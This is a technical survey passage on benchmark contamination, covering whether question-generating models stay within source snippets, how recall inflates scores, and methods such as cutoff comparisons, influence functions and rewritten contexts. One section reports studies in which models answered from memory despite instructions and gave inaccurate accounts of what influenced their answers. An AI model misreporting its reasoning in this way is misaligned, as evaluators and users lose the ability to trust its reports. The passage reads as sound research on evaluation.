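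Constrained decoding can guarantee the form of an answer, but it cannot establish where the idea came from. Before the model chooses a token, software sets the probability of every token that would break a rule to zero. This can ensure that an answer is a four-digit year, or that a supporting quotation is copied exactly from the snippet. But the first rule allows both 1874 and 1931, even if only one of them is in the snippet, and "Paris" satisfies the second whether the model got it from the snippet or already associated lighthouse lenses with the city.

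### Three ways to fail at Carrow Point

A generator that receives the Carrow Point snippet, with an instruction to use nothing else, could still go wrong in these ways:

- **It adds an outside fact.** The generator asks how the lens made the light visible from farther away, and records that it concentrated the light into a beam. Fresnel lenses do this, but the snippet doesn't mention it.
- **It fits a familiar question to the passage.** The generator asks for the title of a person who looks after a lighthouse. The answer, "keeper", is in the snippet, but this is ordinary quiz material that nearly any model can answer.
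- **It corrects the answer to what it remembers.** The generator asks where Ada Renwick moved the light and records "a higher gallery", because lighthouses usually have their lights as high as possible. The snippet says "a lower gallery".

The first question can't be answered from the passage alone because it depends on the added fact. The familiar question arguably follows the instruction, since its answer is in the passage, but it tests recall. The corrected answer is the most harmful, because it penalizes a model that reads carefully and rewards one that relies on the same expectation as the generator. YourBench's quotation check could pass all three, since it doesn't compare the quotation with the answer.

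### What 98% compliance means for 1,000 questions

If a generator obeys the instruction with probability p on each of n questions, and the questions are independent, then:

expected violations = n(1 − p)

chance of no violations = pⁿ

If the generator complies 98% of the time, a benchmark of 1,000 questions should contain 20 violations on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. For an even chance of no violations, the generator would have to comply 99.93% of the time, which is one violation in about 1,400 questions.

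In practice, violations are probably not independent. The generator may repeatedly go beyond a snippet about a famous subject but never do so with an obscure one. As an extreme case, suppose the 1,000 questions come from 100 snippets, ten from each, and the ten questions from a snippet either all comply or all fail. The expected number of violations is still 20, but the chance of none rises to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

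Twenty violations in 1,000 questions would raise a score by only 0.7 points (0.02 × 0.35), given the earlier figures of 95% accuracy on leaked questions and 60% on clean ones. But the 98% compliance rate is only an assumption. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 textbook questions and found 16 that the passage did not fully support, often because the model had added correct information of its own. At that rate, 1,000 questions would include 133 unsupported ones. If a tested model did as well on all of these as on leaked questions, they would add 4.7 points. The check did not count familiar questions whose answers happened to be in the passage.

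### How compliance changes with the number of instructions

A question-writing prompt usually contains several instructions, and models follow each one less reliably as the number grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Some rules set the first word, the closing sentence or the number of paragraphs, for example, and others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table gives the percentage of essays that broke none, and each percentage is based on 160 essays.

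| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Some of the decline occurs because a longer list gives the model more chances to break a rule. If the rules were independent, Claude Sonnet 5's 93.8% on 10 rules would mean it followed each rule 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its essays would satisfy 40 rules. Only 23.8% did, which implies about 96.5% per rule. The drop in per-rule compliance is probably larger than this, because the longer lists contained a higher share of easy rules about single words.

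*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) attributes part of such declines to instructions that are hard to satisfy together, such as limits on word count, sentence count and words per sentence. The number of instructions itself also seems to contribute. Kutomanov tried to isolate this effect with rules that cannot conflict, each of which replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, now an old model, made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 such rules. That limit fell to 18 or 19 when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace.

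Few question-writing prompts have 40 rules, so the first column of the table is the most relevant. Even there, the two best models broke at least one rule in 6% to 8% of their essays. Realistic instructions can be harder. Kutomanov's review covers two benchmarks of this kind:

- AdvancedIF has dialogues written by experts, with up to 20 criteria each. GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of them.
- AgentIF uses long instructions from real software agents. The best model it tested fully satisfied fewer than 30%.

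According to the review, when a researcher gave models a second, harder task alongside their formatting rules, compliance with the rules fell by 2% to 21%, but compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. This is more encouraging, because an instruction to use no outside knowledge is also a prohibition. However, a ban on a source of knowledge is much harder to check than a ban on a word.

This difference limits what all these benchmarks can show about question writing. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) uses programs to check each instruction because its authors consider language models unreliable judges. According to Kutomanov, the study found a success rate with ten instructions of 65.7% when a model judged the output and 21.3% when the program did. No program can check whether a generator used outside knowledge, so an evaluator has to rely on people or on a judge model, which was too generous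 in this study.

### When the passage contradicts stored knowledge

The correction to "a higher gallery" is a knowledge conflict, where the supplied text contradicts what a model has learned. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks a factual question. The paper cites work from 2021 in which models often kept to the memorised fact.

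How often a current model answers from memory instead of the snippet depends on the fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a supplied text was least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted the model's resistance better than the fact's popularity did. If the same is true when models write questions, a generator may be more likely to record an outdated answer when a snippet reports a new office-holder or a revised figure. Recent documents, which evaluators choose to avoid leakage, contain many such facts.

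Models also have difficulty reasoning from a premise they have learned is false. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on the long-term consequences of imagined changes to the world. GPT-5.5 had the best final score, 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. This task is much harder than copying "lower gallery" into an answer key, so the scores do not show how often a generator would get a simple answer wrong.

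In Eliav's second experiment, by contrast, no model made up an answer in 5,760 responses to questions about facts missing from the source text. The source was the Book of Veyra, a computer-generated catalogue of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures. This is reassuring about fabrication, but it doesn't show whether models would set aside stored knowledge, because they had none about Veyra. A model could also pass by declining to answer everything. On a separate set of questions that contained false statements, Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% to 90% as the supplied text grew from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

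A second model could check the answer key, but it may have learned the same associations as the first. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) points out that a judge model given a reference answer must reconcile that answer with what it learned in training. A checker that also associates lights with high places might approve "a higher gallery".

### Why correct answers cannot show that a model obeyed

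Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *From Crawled to Published*, propose a web in which publishers run searchable servers for AI systems. To test the idea, they had GPT-5 mini answer questions from passages their system retrieved. In the prompt, they told the model not to use its internal knowledge and to reply "Not enough context" if the passages lacked the required information.

Two closed-book tests measured how much the model could answer without the passages. The first kept the ban on using outside knowledge but left the context empty. The second asked the model to answer from its own knowledge. The questions came from three benchmarks. KILT-HotpotQA combines facts from two Wikipedia pages, LOONG uses companies' financial filings, and BrowseComp+ has puzzles with clues spread over several web documents.

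| Questions | Ban, no passages | Asked to use memory | Ban, with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-HotpotQA | 0% | 67% | 86% |
| LOONG, single facts | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| LOONG, comparisons | 0% | 6% | 63% |
| BrowseComp+ | 0% | 0% | 79% |

The first column shows that the model appears to have followed the instruction every time the context was empty. It could answer two thirds of the KILT questions from memory but gave none of those answers. An empty context is an easy case, though, because the required information is obviously missing.

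The model followed the instruction less closely when it had some of the evidence. It correctly answered 34 of the 100 KILT questions even though the system had retrieved only part of what they required. The answer was in the retrieved text for 26 of these but not for the other eight. For example, the model correctly named Michael Redgrave as the narrator of a television series when the system had found none of the four marked pieces of evidence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model supplied these eight answers from memory, despite being told not to.

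A few of the correct answers may have been guesses. One of the eight questions asks which prize a British singer's debut album won, and the Mercury Prize is an obvious guess. In the LOONG comparisons, where memory was of little use, the model also chose the right company five times when no retrieved passage mentioned that company. The questions listed the candidates, so the model could have picked the right one by luck.

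The eight KILT answers are detectable only because retrieval failed. For the other 78 correct answers, the model would have given the same reply whether it read the answer or remembered it, so it may have relied on memory more than eight times. The fixed output format did not help either, even though it included a field for stating whether relevant context was present.

A comparison of two web-search agents shows that a total score reveals little about whether answers came from search results or from memory. One agent had to search every time and answer only from the results, while the other could choose whether to search. On KILT, the restricted agent scored 85.7% and the free one 83.0%, although the free agent gave 32% of its answers from memory without citing a page. The scores did not differ by more than 4 points on any benchmark.

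A generator that works from a Wikipedia snippet presents the same difficulty. If it writes a question about the Paris lens and records the right answer, the result is the same whether it took the fact from the snippet or from memory. This may not matter for a single grounded question, but it does when the evaluator takes a high share of correct labels as proof that the generator would also stick to a snippet that contradicted what it learned in pretraining.

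Asking the model what it used is not a reliable alternative. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions with a user's suggested answer and told them to state what they had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of the four repeats.

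They measured balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often a model credited a suggestion that influenced it, and how often it correctly gave no credit to one that made no difference. Guessing scores 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but also credited 65% of the suggestions that made no difference.

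The frontier models were tested only on suggestions from users, and they may describe their use of a passage more accurately. Zhou and colleagues raised the balanced accuracy of four open models to between 0.85 and 0.90 by fine-tuning them on correct statements of influence. The fine-tuned models still make errors, and a statement that an answer depended on the snippet does not rule out a fact from outside the snippet elsewhere in the question.

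### Perfect obedience and a memorised snippet

Instructing the generator to use only the snippet does not change what the tested model knows. If the tested model was trained on the source, it can answer some questions from memory even when the generator follows the instruction exactly.

Let v be the share of questions that go beyond the snippet, k the share of the snippet's facts that the tested model already knows, and k′ the share of the added outside facts that it knows. The share of leaked questions is then:

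λ = (1 − v)k + vk′

GPT-4o correctly answered 52.6% of the PreciseWikiQA questions without their Wikipedia passages, so k = 0.53 is realistic for a well-known source. With v = 0.02 and k′ = 0.95, 54% of the questions leak. If the generator never violated the instruction, 53% would still leak. If the same generator instead used a source the tested model has never seen, k would be close to zero and only about 2% would leak.

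Instructions can also fail to fix other problems. In the translation tests, telling generators to vary topic, length and style did not remove self-bias.

### Models trained on text without names

Another approach is to change the generator itself, so that it has less knowledge to add. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used software to find the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text and replace each with a placeholder. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout one document but not across documents, so the model cannot connect facts about Fresnel from different pages. With placeholders, the first sentences about Carrow Point might read:

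> Building-A first shone in 1874. A Place-B workshop supplied its Person-C lens.

For each design, they trained one model on ordinary text and another, the knowledgeless model, on the anonymised version, then fine-tuned both on each test. The largest models had 3 billion weights each. Without the passages, the ordinary model answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions and the knowledgeless model 1.9%, so the latter had lost most of its factual recall. It could still read, and with the passages it did slightly better than the ordinary model, 53.9% to 50.5%.

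The size of the drop calls for some caution because the ordinary model's 39.7% is surprisingly high for such a small model, and the knowledgeless model normally receives anonymised questions. A model cannot recall where "Person-C" was born, so anonymising the questions could lower the score by itself. The paper's ablation table lists the same low recall without anonymised inputs, but the text does not discuss that result.

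The method works best when used from the start of training. In a smaller experiment, an ordinary model answered 34.1% of closed-book questions and a knowledgeless model answered 2.9%. When Cohen and colleagues continued training the ordinary model on anonymised text, its score fell only to 28.5%. A developer would therefore have to train a new generator from scratch, and could not use a little extra training to convert one that already writes good questions.

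No one has shown that a knowledgeless model can write a benchmark. Cohen and colleagues tested models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on at most 20 billion tokens, on reading, fact-checking and reasoning. Their 1-billion-parameter knowledgeless model averaged 65.8% on a set of language-understanding tests. This was slightly above its ordinary counterpart but below the 68.5% of the published Llama model, which has the same design but had far more training. Writing a clear question with a correct answer may need a much larger model.

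The training text also still contains much knowledge. The software missed roughly 13% of names, and the researchers deliberately left numbers and dates. Descriptions such as "the 44th President" can identify a person without a name. General knowledge also remains, so a knowledgeless generator might still produce a question about what a lighthouse keeper is called, or move the light to a higher gallery. Because it receives only "Place-B" where the snippet says "Paris", it cannot detect that the answer to the question about the lens is easy to guess.

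## Two kinds of question from the same papers: what rewriting does to recall

Even a generator that stays within its snippet cannot change what the tested model remembers of the source, but the form of question it writes affects how much that memory helps. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) compared cloze questions made from research papers with problems that a model wrote from the same material. Models did worse on cloze questions from papers newer than their training cutoffs, which suggests that they remembered something of the older papers. Their performance on the model-written problems showed no such decline.

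### Why researchers look for a decline

A model cannot have memorised a question that appeared after developers collected its training text. If it does well on older questions and badly on newer ones, the older ones may have leaked. In the symbols used earlier:

change after the cutoff = d − (λ₁ − λ₂)(m − a)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of leaked questions before and after the cutoff, and m − a is the gain in accuracy on a leaked question. The term d is the change in accuracy due to newer questions being easier (positive) or harder (negative). Declines are usually interpreted as if d and λ₂ were both zero. In that case, with λ₁ = 0.20 and m − a = 0.35, accuracy would fall by 7 points.

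Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, used the training cutoff as a natural experiment. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training text mostly ended in September 2021, on contest problems from Codeforces and mathematical puzzles from Project Euler. Neither model solved any of the roughly 70 Project Euler puzzles released after the cutoff.

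Newer problems might be harder, so Roberts and colleagues accounted for each problem's official difficulty rating and counted how often it appeared on GitHub. Among Codeforces problems of equal difficulty, GPT-4 did better on those that were more common on GitHub, but only when the problems were older. Rising difficulty alone would not explain this, although they acknowledge that a hidden factor might.

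*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea. It collects programming contest problems and records their release dates, so that evaluators can test a model only on problems newer than its cutoff. A DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems released after its cutoff. But scores on AtCoder, another contest site, were fairly stable for all models, and the Claude 3 models showed no sharp drop around their August 2023 cutoff.

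Evaluators still use this check. *InteractBench* (2026), another benchmark of contest problems, plots each model's average score on all problems released in or after a given year, and reports gradual changes with no sudden drop. But averaging over all later years would make a sudden drop look smaller. If two years of clean problems follow the last leaked year, moving the starting point past that year lowers the average by only a third of the true drop between leaked and clean problems.

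### Problems that a model wrote from research papers

An earlier study by a different team, *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025), found scores moving the other way. *RealMath* used o3-mini to pick out theorems with a single exact answer and turn each into a question. For example, a theorem that counts the three-vertex cliques in a certain graph became a question with the answer q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48. One batch of 4,000 papers contained 14,747 theorems but produced only 280 usable questions.

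GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all did better on papers from 2025 than on papers from 2022, although only the older papers came before the models' training cutoffs. The researchers think the models were more familiar with the topics of recent papers because they had trained on a lot of mathematics written shortly before their cutoffs. They doubt that mathematics had become easier.

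*Test of Time* began with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted to arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025, of which 1,098 remained after filtering. From these, o4-mini wrote 1,643 multi-step problems, and it also graded eight models' answers. Accuracy averaged 2.19 percentage points higher after the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78. The table lists the mathematics results in percent, from the largest rise to the largest fall.

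| Model | Change | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | 19.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.1 | 39.3 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | +2.8 | 33.0 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.2 | 32.8 | 35.0 |
| o4-mini | +1.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | 27.9 | 29.4 |
| o3-mini | −3.5 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −5.2 | 24.4 | 19.2 |

These changes average only +0.8, so most of the overall rise came from physics. None is clearly different from zero. Even if the cutoff divided the 856 mathematics problems evenly, a model with 40% accuracy would have a standard error of 3.3 points on its change.

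The confidence interval for the average is probably too narrow as well. With all 1,643 problems, one model's standard error would be at least 2.4 points. All eight models answered the same problems, so averaging over them reduces that error only to the extent that they fail on different ones. If the true standard error were 2.4, the interval would run from about −2.5 to +6.9. That range includes zero, so the average may not have risen, but it still excludes a large average decline.

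### Cloze questions on the same papers

The researchers made two sets of cloze questions from paper abstracts, one from *RealMath*'s papers and the other from their own collection. A judge model marked the answers, and the table shows the percentage marked correct in each set.

| Source of the abstracts | Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMath | GPT-4o-mini | 33.86 | 30.03 | −3.83 |
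| RealMath | Llama 3.1 405B | 48.14 | 42.89 | −5.25 |
| RealMath | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.07 | 41.53 | −3.54 |
| Test of Time | o4-mini | 49.70 | 49.00 | −0.70 |
| Test of Time | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.00 | 37.70 | −2.30 |
| Test of Time | Llama 4 Scout | 34.20 | 32.70 | −1.50 |

The first three models are the ones that had improved on *RealMath*'s own problems. Results were similar on two measures of word overlap, ROUGE-L and BLEU, with 11 of 12 scores lower after the cutoff.

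The declines in the second set are small. For a model with 40% accuracy, it would take about 17,000 questions, ten times as many as the main experiment had, for a fall of 1.5 points to equal two standard errors. The falls of 3.5 to 5.3 points in the RealMath set would take between 1,400 and 3,100. One possible reason for the difference is that RealMath's older papers had been online longer. They come from 2022, so other websites had plenty of time to copy and discuss them before the cutoffs. The other collection has no gap in its dates, and a paper posted a month before the cutoff may barely have entered the training text.

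*Test of Time* tests three models on both kinds of question. After the cutoff, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout gained 1.6, 1.5 and 4.1 points on the mathematics problems but lost 0.7, 2.3 and 1.5 points on the cloze questions. This contrast is more informative than either set of changes alone, because a general drift in the papers' difficulty should affect both kinds of question.

The two kinds of question test different abilities. A cloze question asks for the missing words of an abstract, and a model can do well by remembering the abstract or by knowing the field's usual phrases. Terms that came into use after the training cutoff would lower its score even if it had never memorised an abstract. The other kind requires a calculation or an argument, so remembering the paper may help less.

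The questions also draw on different parts of the paper. An abstract appears in many places, including listing pages and search indexes, while a theorem may appear only in the paper itself, so models probably recall abstracts better whatever the form of the question. A fairer comparison would ask for the same fact in both forms, as in the two questions about the year the keeper of Carrow Point moved the light.

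### Rewriting questions that had shown a decline

Two further experiments come closer to this by rewriting existing questions. In one, Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024. They instructed it to keep the algorithm and the difficulty but change the names, the setting and the values in the test cases. In one example, a task to find two numbers in an array that add up to a target becomes one about two weights in a list. GPT-4o and GPT-4 no longer showed a clear decline on the rewritten problems.

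The experiment leaves out the most striking case, DeepSeek's instruction-tuned model. The researchers could not retest it because, they write, its developer had withdrawn it. But Jain and colleagues list that model among the open ones, so anyone with a copy of the weights could still run it. Rewriting the test cases can also introduce mistakes. If 10% of the rewritten problems on each side of the cutoff became unsolvable, any decline would shrink by a tenth.

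The other experiment used multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia. This time o4-mini rewrote the question but not the options or the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline shrank from 2.65 to 0.62 points and GPT-4o-mini's from 7.59 to 4.99, while GPT-4 went from a decline of 1.04 points to a rise of 2.81.

A model should do worse on questions about events after its training cutoff, even if it was not trained on any test questions, so a decline here is not a sign of contamination in the usual sense. Most of the decline should remain after rewording, since the questions still require knowledge of what happened. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this. About a third of its decline may have come from familiar wording, because the original questions used Wikipedia's own text, and the rest from a lack of knowledge about the events. GPT-4's rise is harder to explain, since the events were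 not in its training data. It may be chance, or the rewording may have given away some answers.

### Tracing an answer to a training document

Accuracy shows only indirectly whether a model used a particular paper. Influence functions offer a more direct estimate of how a model's output would change if one training document had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model for every document would cost far too much, so the method calculates two small changes to the model's weights. One is the change that would make the answer to a question more probable, and the other is the change that more training on the document would cause. If the two point in the same direction, the document gets a high score:

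influence of document z ≈ −∇f · (G + δI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

f is the log-probability of the answer, L(z) is the model's loss on the document, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of weight change that increases a quantity fastest. G corrects for the model being more sensitive to some weight changes than others, and the small constant δ keeps the calculation stable.

In a simplified example without that correction, a model has two weights, and the answer becomes more probable when the weights move in the direction (3, 1). A document that pushes the weights by (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and one that pushes them by (−1, 2) scores 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. More training on the first document would make the answer more likely, and more on the second would make it less likely.

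Zhang, Dev and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights and public training data. They chose 40 papers from that data and created one cloze question and one model-written question for each. For every question, they ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents that included the 40 papers.

| | Cloze questions | Model-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Source paper ranked first | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
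| Source paper among the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Even the lower figure shows a connection with the source, since a random pick from the 10,000 documents would be the right paper only 0.01% of the time.

It is less clear that the rankings measure memory. A cloze question repeats a sentence from its source, so training on that document would make the missing words more probable. This could happen even with a paper the model had never seen, because the formula needs only the document's text and the model's current weights. The researchers could check by adding 40 papers that were not in OLMo 2's training data. If those also ranked first for their own cloze questions, the method would be detecting shared wording.

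### Less recall, or recall that the check misses

These results have two possible readings. Rewriting may reduce recall, so that a model has to work out answers it would otherwise have remembered. The score would then be closer to the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Alternatively, recall may still inflate the score as much as before but no longer produce the usual sign of leakage, which would make the problem harder for evaluators to notice.

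The formula for the change after the cutoff shows two ways recall could go unnoticed. Newer questions might be easier, which would offset the effect of recall. In the example above, the change would be zero if they were 7 points easier. Newer questions might also leak as often as older ones, making λ₁ − λ₂ close to zero. This can happen when new documents report old facts, as with the cybersecurity survey in TEMPORA-0325. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found such cases among newly published fact-checks, including one about a fireworks display cancelled in 2022.

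The LiveCodeBench experiment is the best evidence that rewriting reduces recall. It uses the same problems before and after rewriting, so each month's problems should be about as hard after rewriting as before. If GPT-4o still recalled the older solutions as easily, the decline should have remained. But models in the studies by Yang and colleagues and by Spiesberger and colleagues benefited from training on reworded test questions, so rewording does not always block recall.

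For the problems written from research papers, the evidence does not favour either reading. *RealMath* normally gives the tested model the paper's text up to the theorem. Without that text, o4-mini's accuracy on computer science questions fell from 42.3% to 21.6%, so it still answered about half as many correctly. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues conclude that models can often infer what the notation means. But o4-mini may also have remembered the papers, which date from May 2022 to October 2023. Its cutoff is June 2024, according to *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents.

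*Test of Time* explicitly does not claim that finding no decline rules out contamination. Its influence experiment cannot show which reading is right either, because all 40 papers were in the training data and there was no comparison with newer ones. A more direct test would be to train two copies of an open model, each on a different half of a set of new papers, and give both the same model-written problems. If each copy did better on problems from its own half, recall would still be helping.

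### Allowing for difficulty

The researchers list varying paper difficulty as a possible confounder. They also suggest that arXiv may include more trivial papers as it grows, which would make newer problems easier. This would raise d and could hide a decline caused by leakage.

*FIRE-Bench*, in which agents try to rediscover published findings, deals with this by comparing older and newer tasks of similar difficulty. An agent based on o4-mini averaged 64.6 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 42.1 on those from after it. Its average rose from 28.7 to 33.7 on medium tasks and from 12.2 to 20.1 on hard ones. The paper reports no consistent advantage for older tasks, but with only 40 tasks, the margins of error are wide.

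Another control, which needs no difficulty ratings, is to compare models with different cutoffs on the same questions. Any change in difficulty should affect them about equally. Suppose an older model's training text ends in December 2023 and a newer model's in December 2024. The older model scores 30% on papers from 2024 and 33% on papers from 2025, so the later questions seem 3 points easier. The newer model scores 45% and 44%. It should have gained 3 points but lost 1, which suggests that leakage added about 4 points to its score on the 2024 papers. The eight models in *Test of Time* have several different cutoffs, so its data may already allow this comparison.

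### Separating skill from authorship

o4-mini wrote the problems, graded the answers and was also one of the eight models tested. It came first in physics, and in mathematics it and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, were well ahead of the rest. This could be skill, self-bias or both. Similarly, in *RealMath*, o3-mini was the question writer and judge, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini took the top two places on research papers. But GPT-4o-mini, also from OpenAI, came last of nine there, so sharing a developer with the generator is not enough to do well.

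An advantage on problems it wrote itself would not alone hide a decline in o4-mini's scores, because it would raise them on old and new papers alike. It could hide one if the advantage changed over time, which is possible because o4-mini's own training cutoff, June 2024, falls in the middle of the period the papers cover. For older papers, o4-mini may have written problems partly from memory, while for newer ones it had to rely more on the text.

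To separate skill from authorship, at least two models should write problems from the same papers and answer both sets. Suppose o4-mini scores 50% on its own problems and 46% on Gemini's, while Gemini scores 42% on o4-mini's problems and 44% on its own. Then o4-mini leads by 8 points on its own test and by 2 on Gemini's. If each model gains equally from having written the questions:

difference in skill = (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 points

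advantage from authorship = (8 − 2) / 2 = 3 points

The same grader should mark both sets, and it should not be either of the two models. When the answers are formulas, as in *RealMath*, algebra software could check many of them without a model.

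## New, altered and invented sources

Some researchers use sources whose answers the tested model cannot have memorised, because rewording a question doesn't change what the model has memorised from the source. They have tried facts that changed after the training cutoff, real texts with an altered fact, old benchmark items with new names, and documents about invented events. When a fact has changed or been altered, the model may have memorised the old answer and must override it as well as read the text, a difficulty that invented events avoid.

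### Facts that changed after the cutoff

The simplest remedy is to collect new text, as YourBench did for TEMPORA-0325. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) object in *AntiLeakBench* that newly collected text can still contain old knowledge, for example when a website republishes an exam question.

Wu and colleagues therefore select individual facts instead of whole documents. They use Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, often with start and end dates. Their software works in four steps:

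1. It sorts the facts about each subject and relation by start date. The footballer Lionel Messi's teams, for example, include Paris Saint-Germain from August 2021 and Inter Miami from July 2023.
2. If the object changed after the tested model's cutoff, the new object becomes the answer. The software skips cases such as a player who returns to his old club.
3. It finds a version of the Wikipedia article from after the change and checks that the summary names both the subject and the new object.
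4. It fills in a ready-made template for the relation, which gives "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?"

The questions come from templates, so no generator could add its own knowledge or give related models an advantage. Three graduate students checked 200 items and judged about 97% of the answers correct. However, the templates produce only simple questions about topics such as teams and public offices. The software can make harder ones by linking facts, as in a question about the head coach of Messi's team.

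Most of the models did worse on facts from after their cutoffs, even though they had the article in front of them and the prompt told them to use it. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory had inflated the scores on older facts. But there is a second possible cause. Let m be a model's accuracy when its memory agrees with the article, a its accuracy when it remembers nothing relevant, and c its accuracy when its memory contradicts the article. Then:

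decline = m − c = (m − a) + (a − c)

Suppose the three values are 0.92, 0.88 and 0.80. Accuracy falls by 12 points, from 0.92 to 0.80, but recall had added only 4 of those points. The other 8 are lost because the old answer interferes with reading.

A multiple-choice version of the test, which includes the outdated answer (such as Paris Saint-Germain) as an option, suggests this interference is real. Over the period studied, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. By the end, about nine in ten of its errors were outdated answers. Some of these errors may come from misreading the article, since an article on a player usually also mentions his former clubs.

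Wu and colleagues describe their method as strictly free of contamination, but it has some gaps:

- The recorded start date may be later than the news. Clubs announce transfers and countries elect presidents before the change takes effect, so a model with a cutoff in between could already know the answer.
- A chain of facts can end in an answer that did not change. One question asks for the nationality of the head coach of an American football player's team. The answer is the United States, and a model that remembers the player's previous team would very probably give the same answer.
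- The published averages include facts from before some models' cutoffs. Seven models answered questions about changes between May 2023 and July 2024. Mistral-Nemo's cutoff is April 2024 and Gemma-2-9B's is an estimated June 2024, so they could have learned most of these facts in training. They also had the two highest averages among the open models, although they may simply be better at reading.

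### Contexts that contradict the remembered answer

In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) repair existing benchmarks. They look for questions that a model may be answering from memory, then alter the accompanying text so that the remembered answer is wrong. In their example, the answer changes from "Dubai" to "Mars".

They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to find the leaked questions in four benchmarks with long contexts. A question counts as leaked if the model does any of the following:

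- It answers correctly without the context.
- It has the context but answers a reworded version of the question incorrectly.
- It has the context but still gives the original answer after the question has changed so that this answer should be wrong.

This rule flagged between 61% and 81% of the questions in each benchmark as leaked. That is probably an overestimate, because only the closed-book test isolates memory. A model can fail a reworded question because it is difficult. It can also give the original answer to a changed question by reading carelessly, since that answer is still in the context. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, the rule flagged 61%, but the best of nine other models answered only 27% without the context.

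To repair a question, DeepSeek-R1 first answers it and explains its reasoning. The software uses that explanation to find the parts of the context that support the answer. A model then proposes a plausible wrong answer and rewrites the supporting sentences to fit it, changing as little else as possible. It produces several versions, and the software chooses one with this score:

score of a rewrite = PPL(q) − PPL(q | rewrite)

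Perplexity (PPL) is high when a model assigns a text low probability. PPL(q) is the perplexity of the question alone, and PPL(q | rewrite) is its perplexity after the rewritten passage. Fang and colleagues interpret a high score as a strong contradiction of the model's knowledge. However, PPL(q) is the same for every version, so the rule picks the passage that gives the question the lowest perplexity. This favours passages closely related to the question, whether or not they contradict the model's knowledge.

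Scores fell sharply on most of the rewritten benchmarks. The researchers also tried a simpler rewrite with a random alternative answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia pages.

| Model | Original | Random answer | Chosen to contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 | 50 | 42 |
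| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 43 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 44 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 42 | 48 |
| Average of all ten models | 60 | 45 | 41 |

On average, a random answer caused about three quarters of the full decline. Fang and colleagues see the rest as evidence that their own rewrites resist cheating better. But any new answer makes the remembered one wrong, so it is unclear how the chosen answers could block more recall than random ones.

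There are at least three possible reasons for the overall decline. Models can no longer rely on memory, which is the intended effect. They may also reject a text that contradicts what they learned in training, which is arguably reasonable for a passage about Mars. Finally, some rewritten items may be faulty. The contexts are long, and if the software misses a mention of "Dubai" in one passage, the text contradicts itself.

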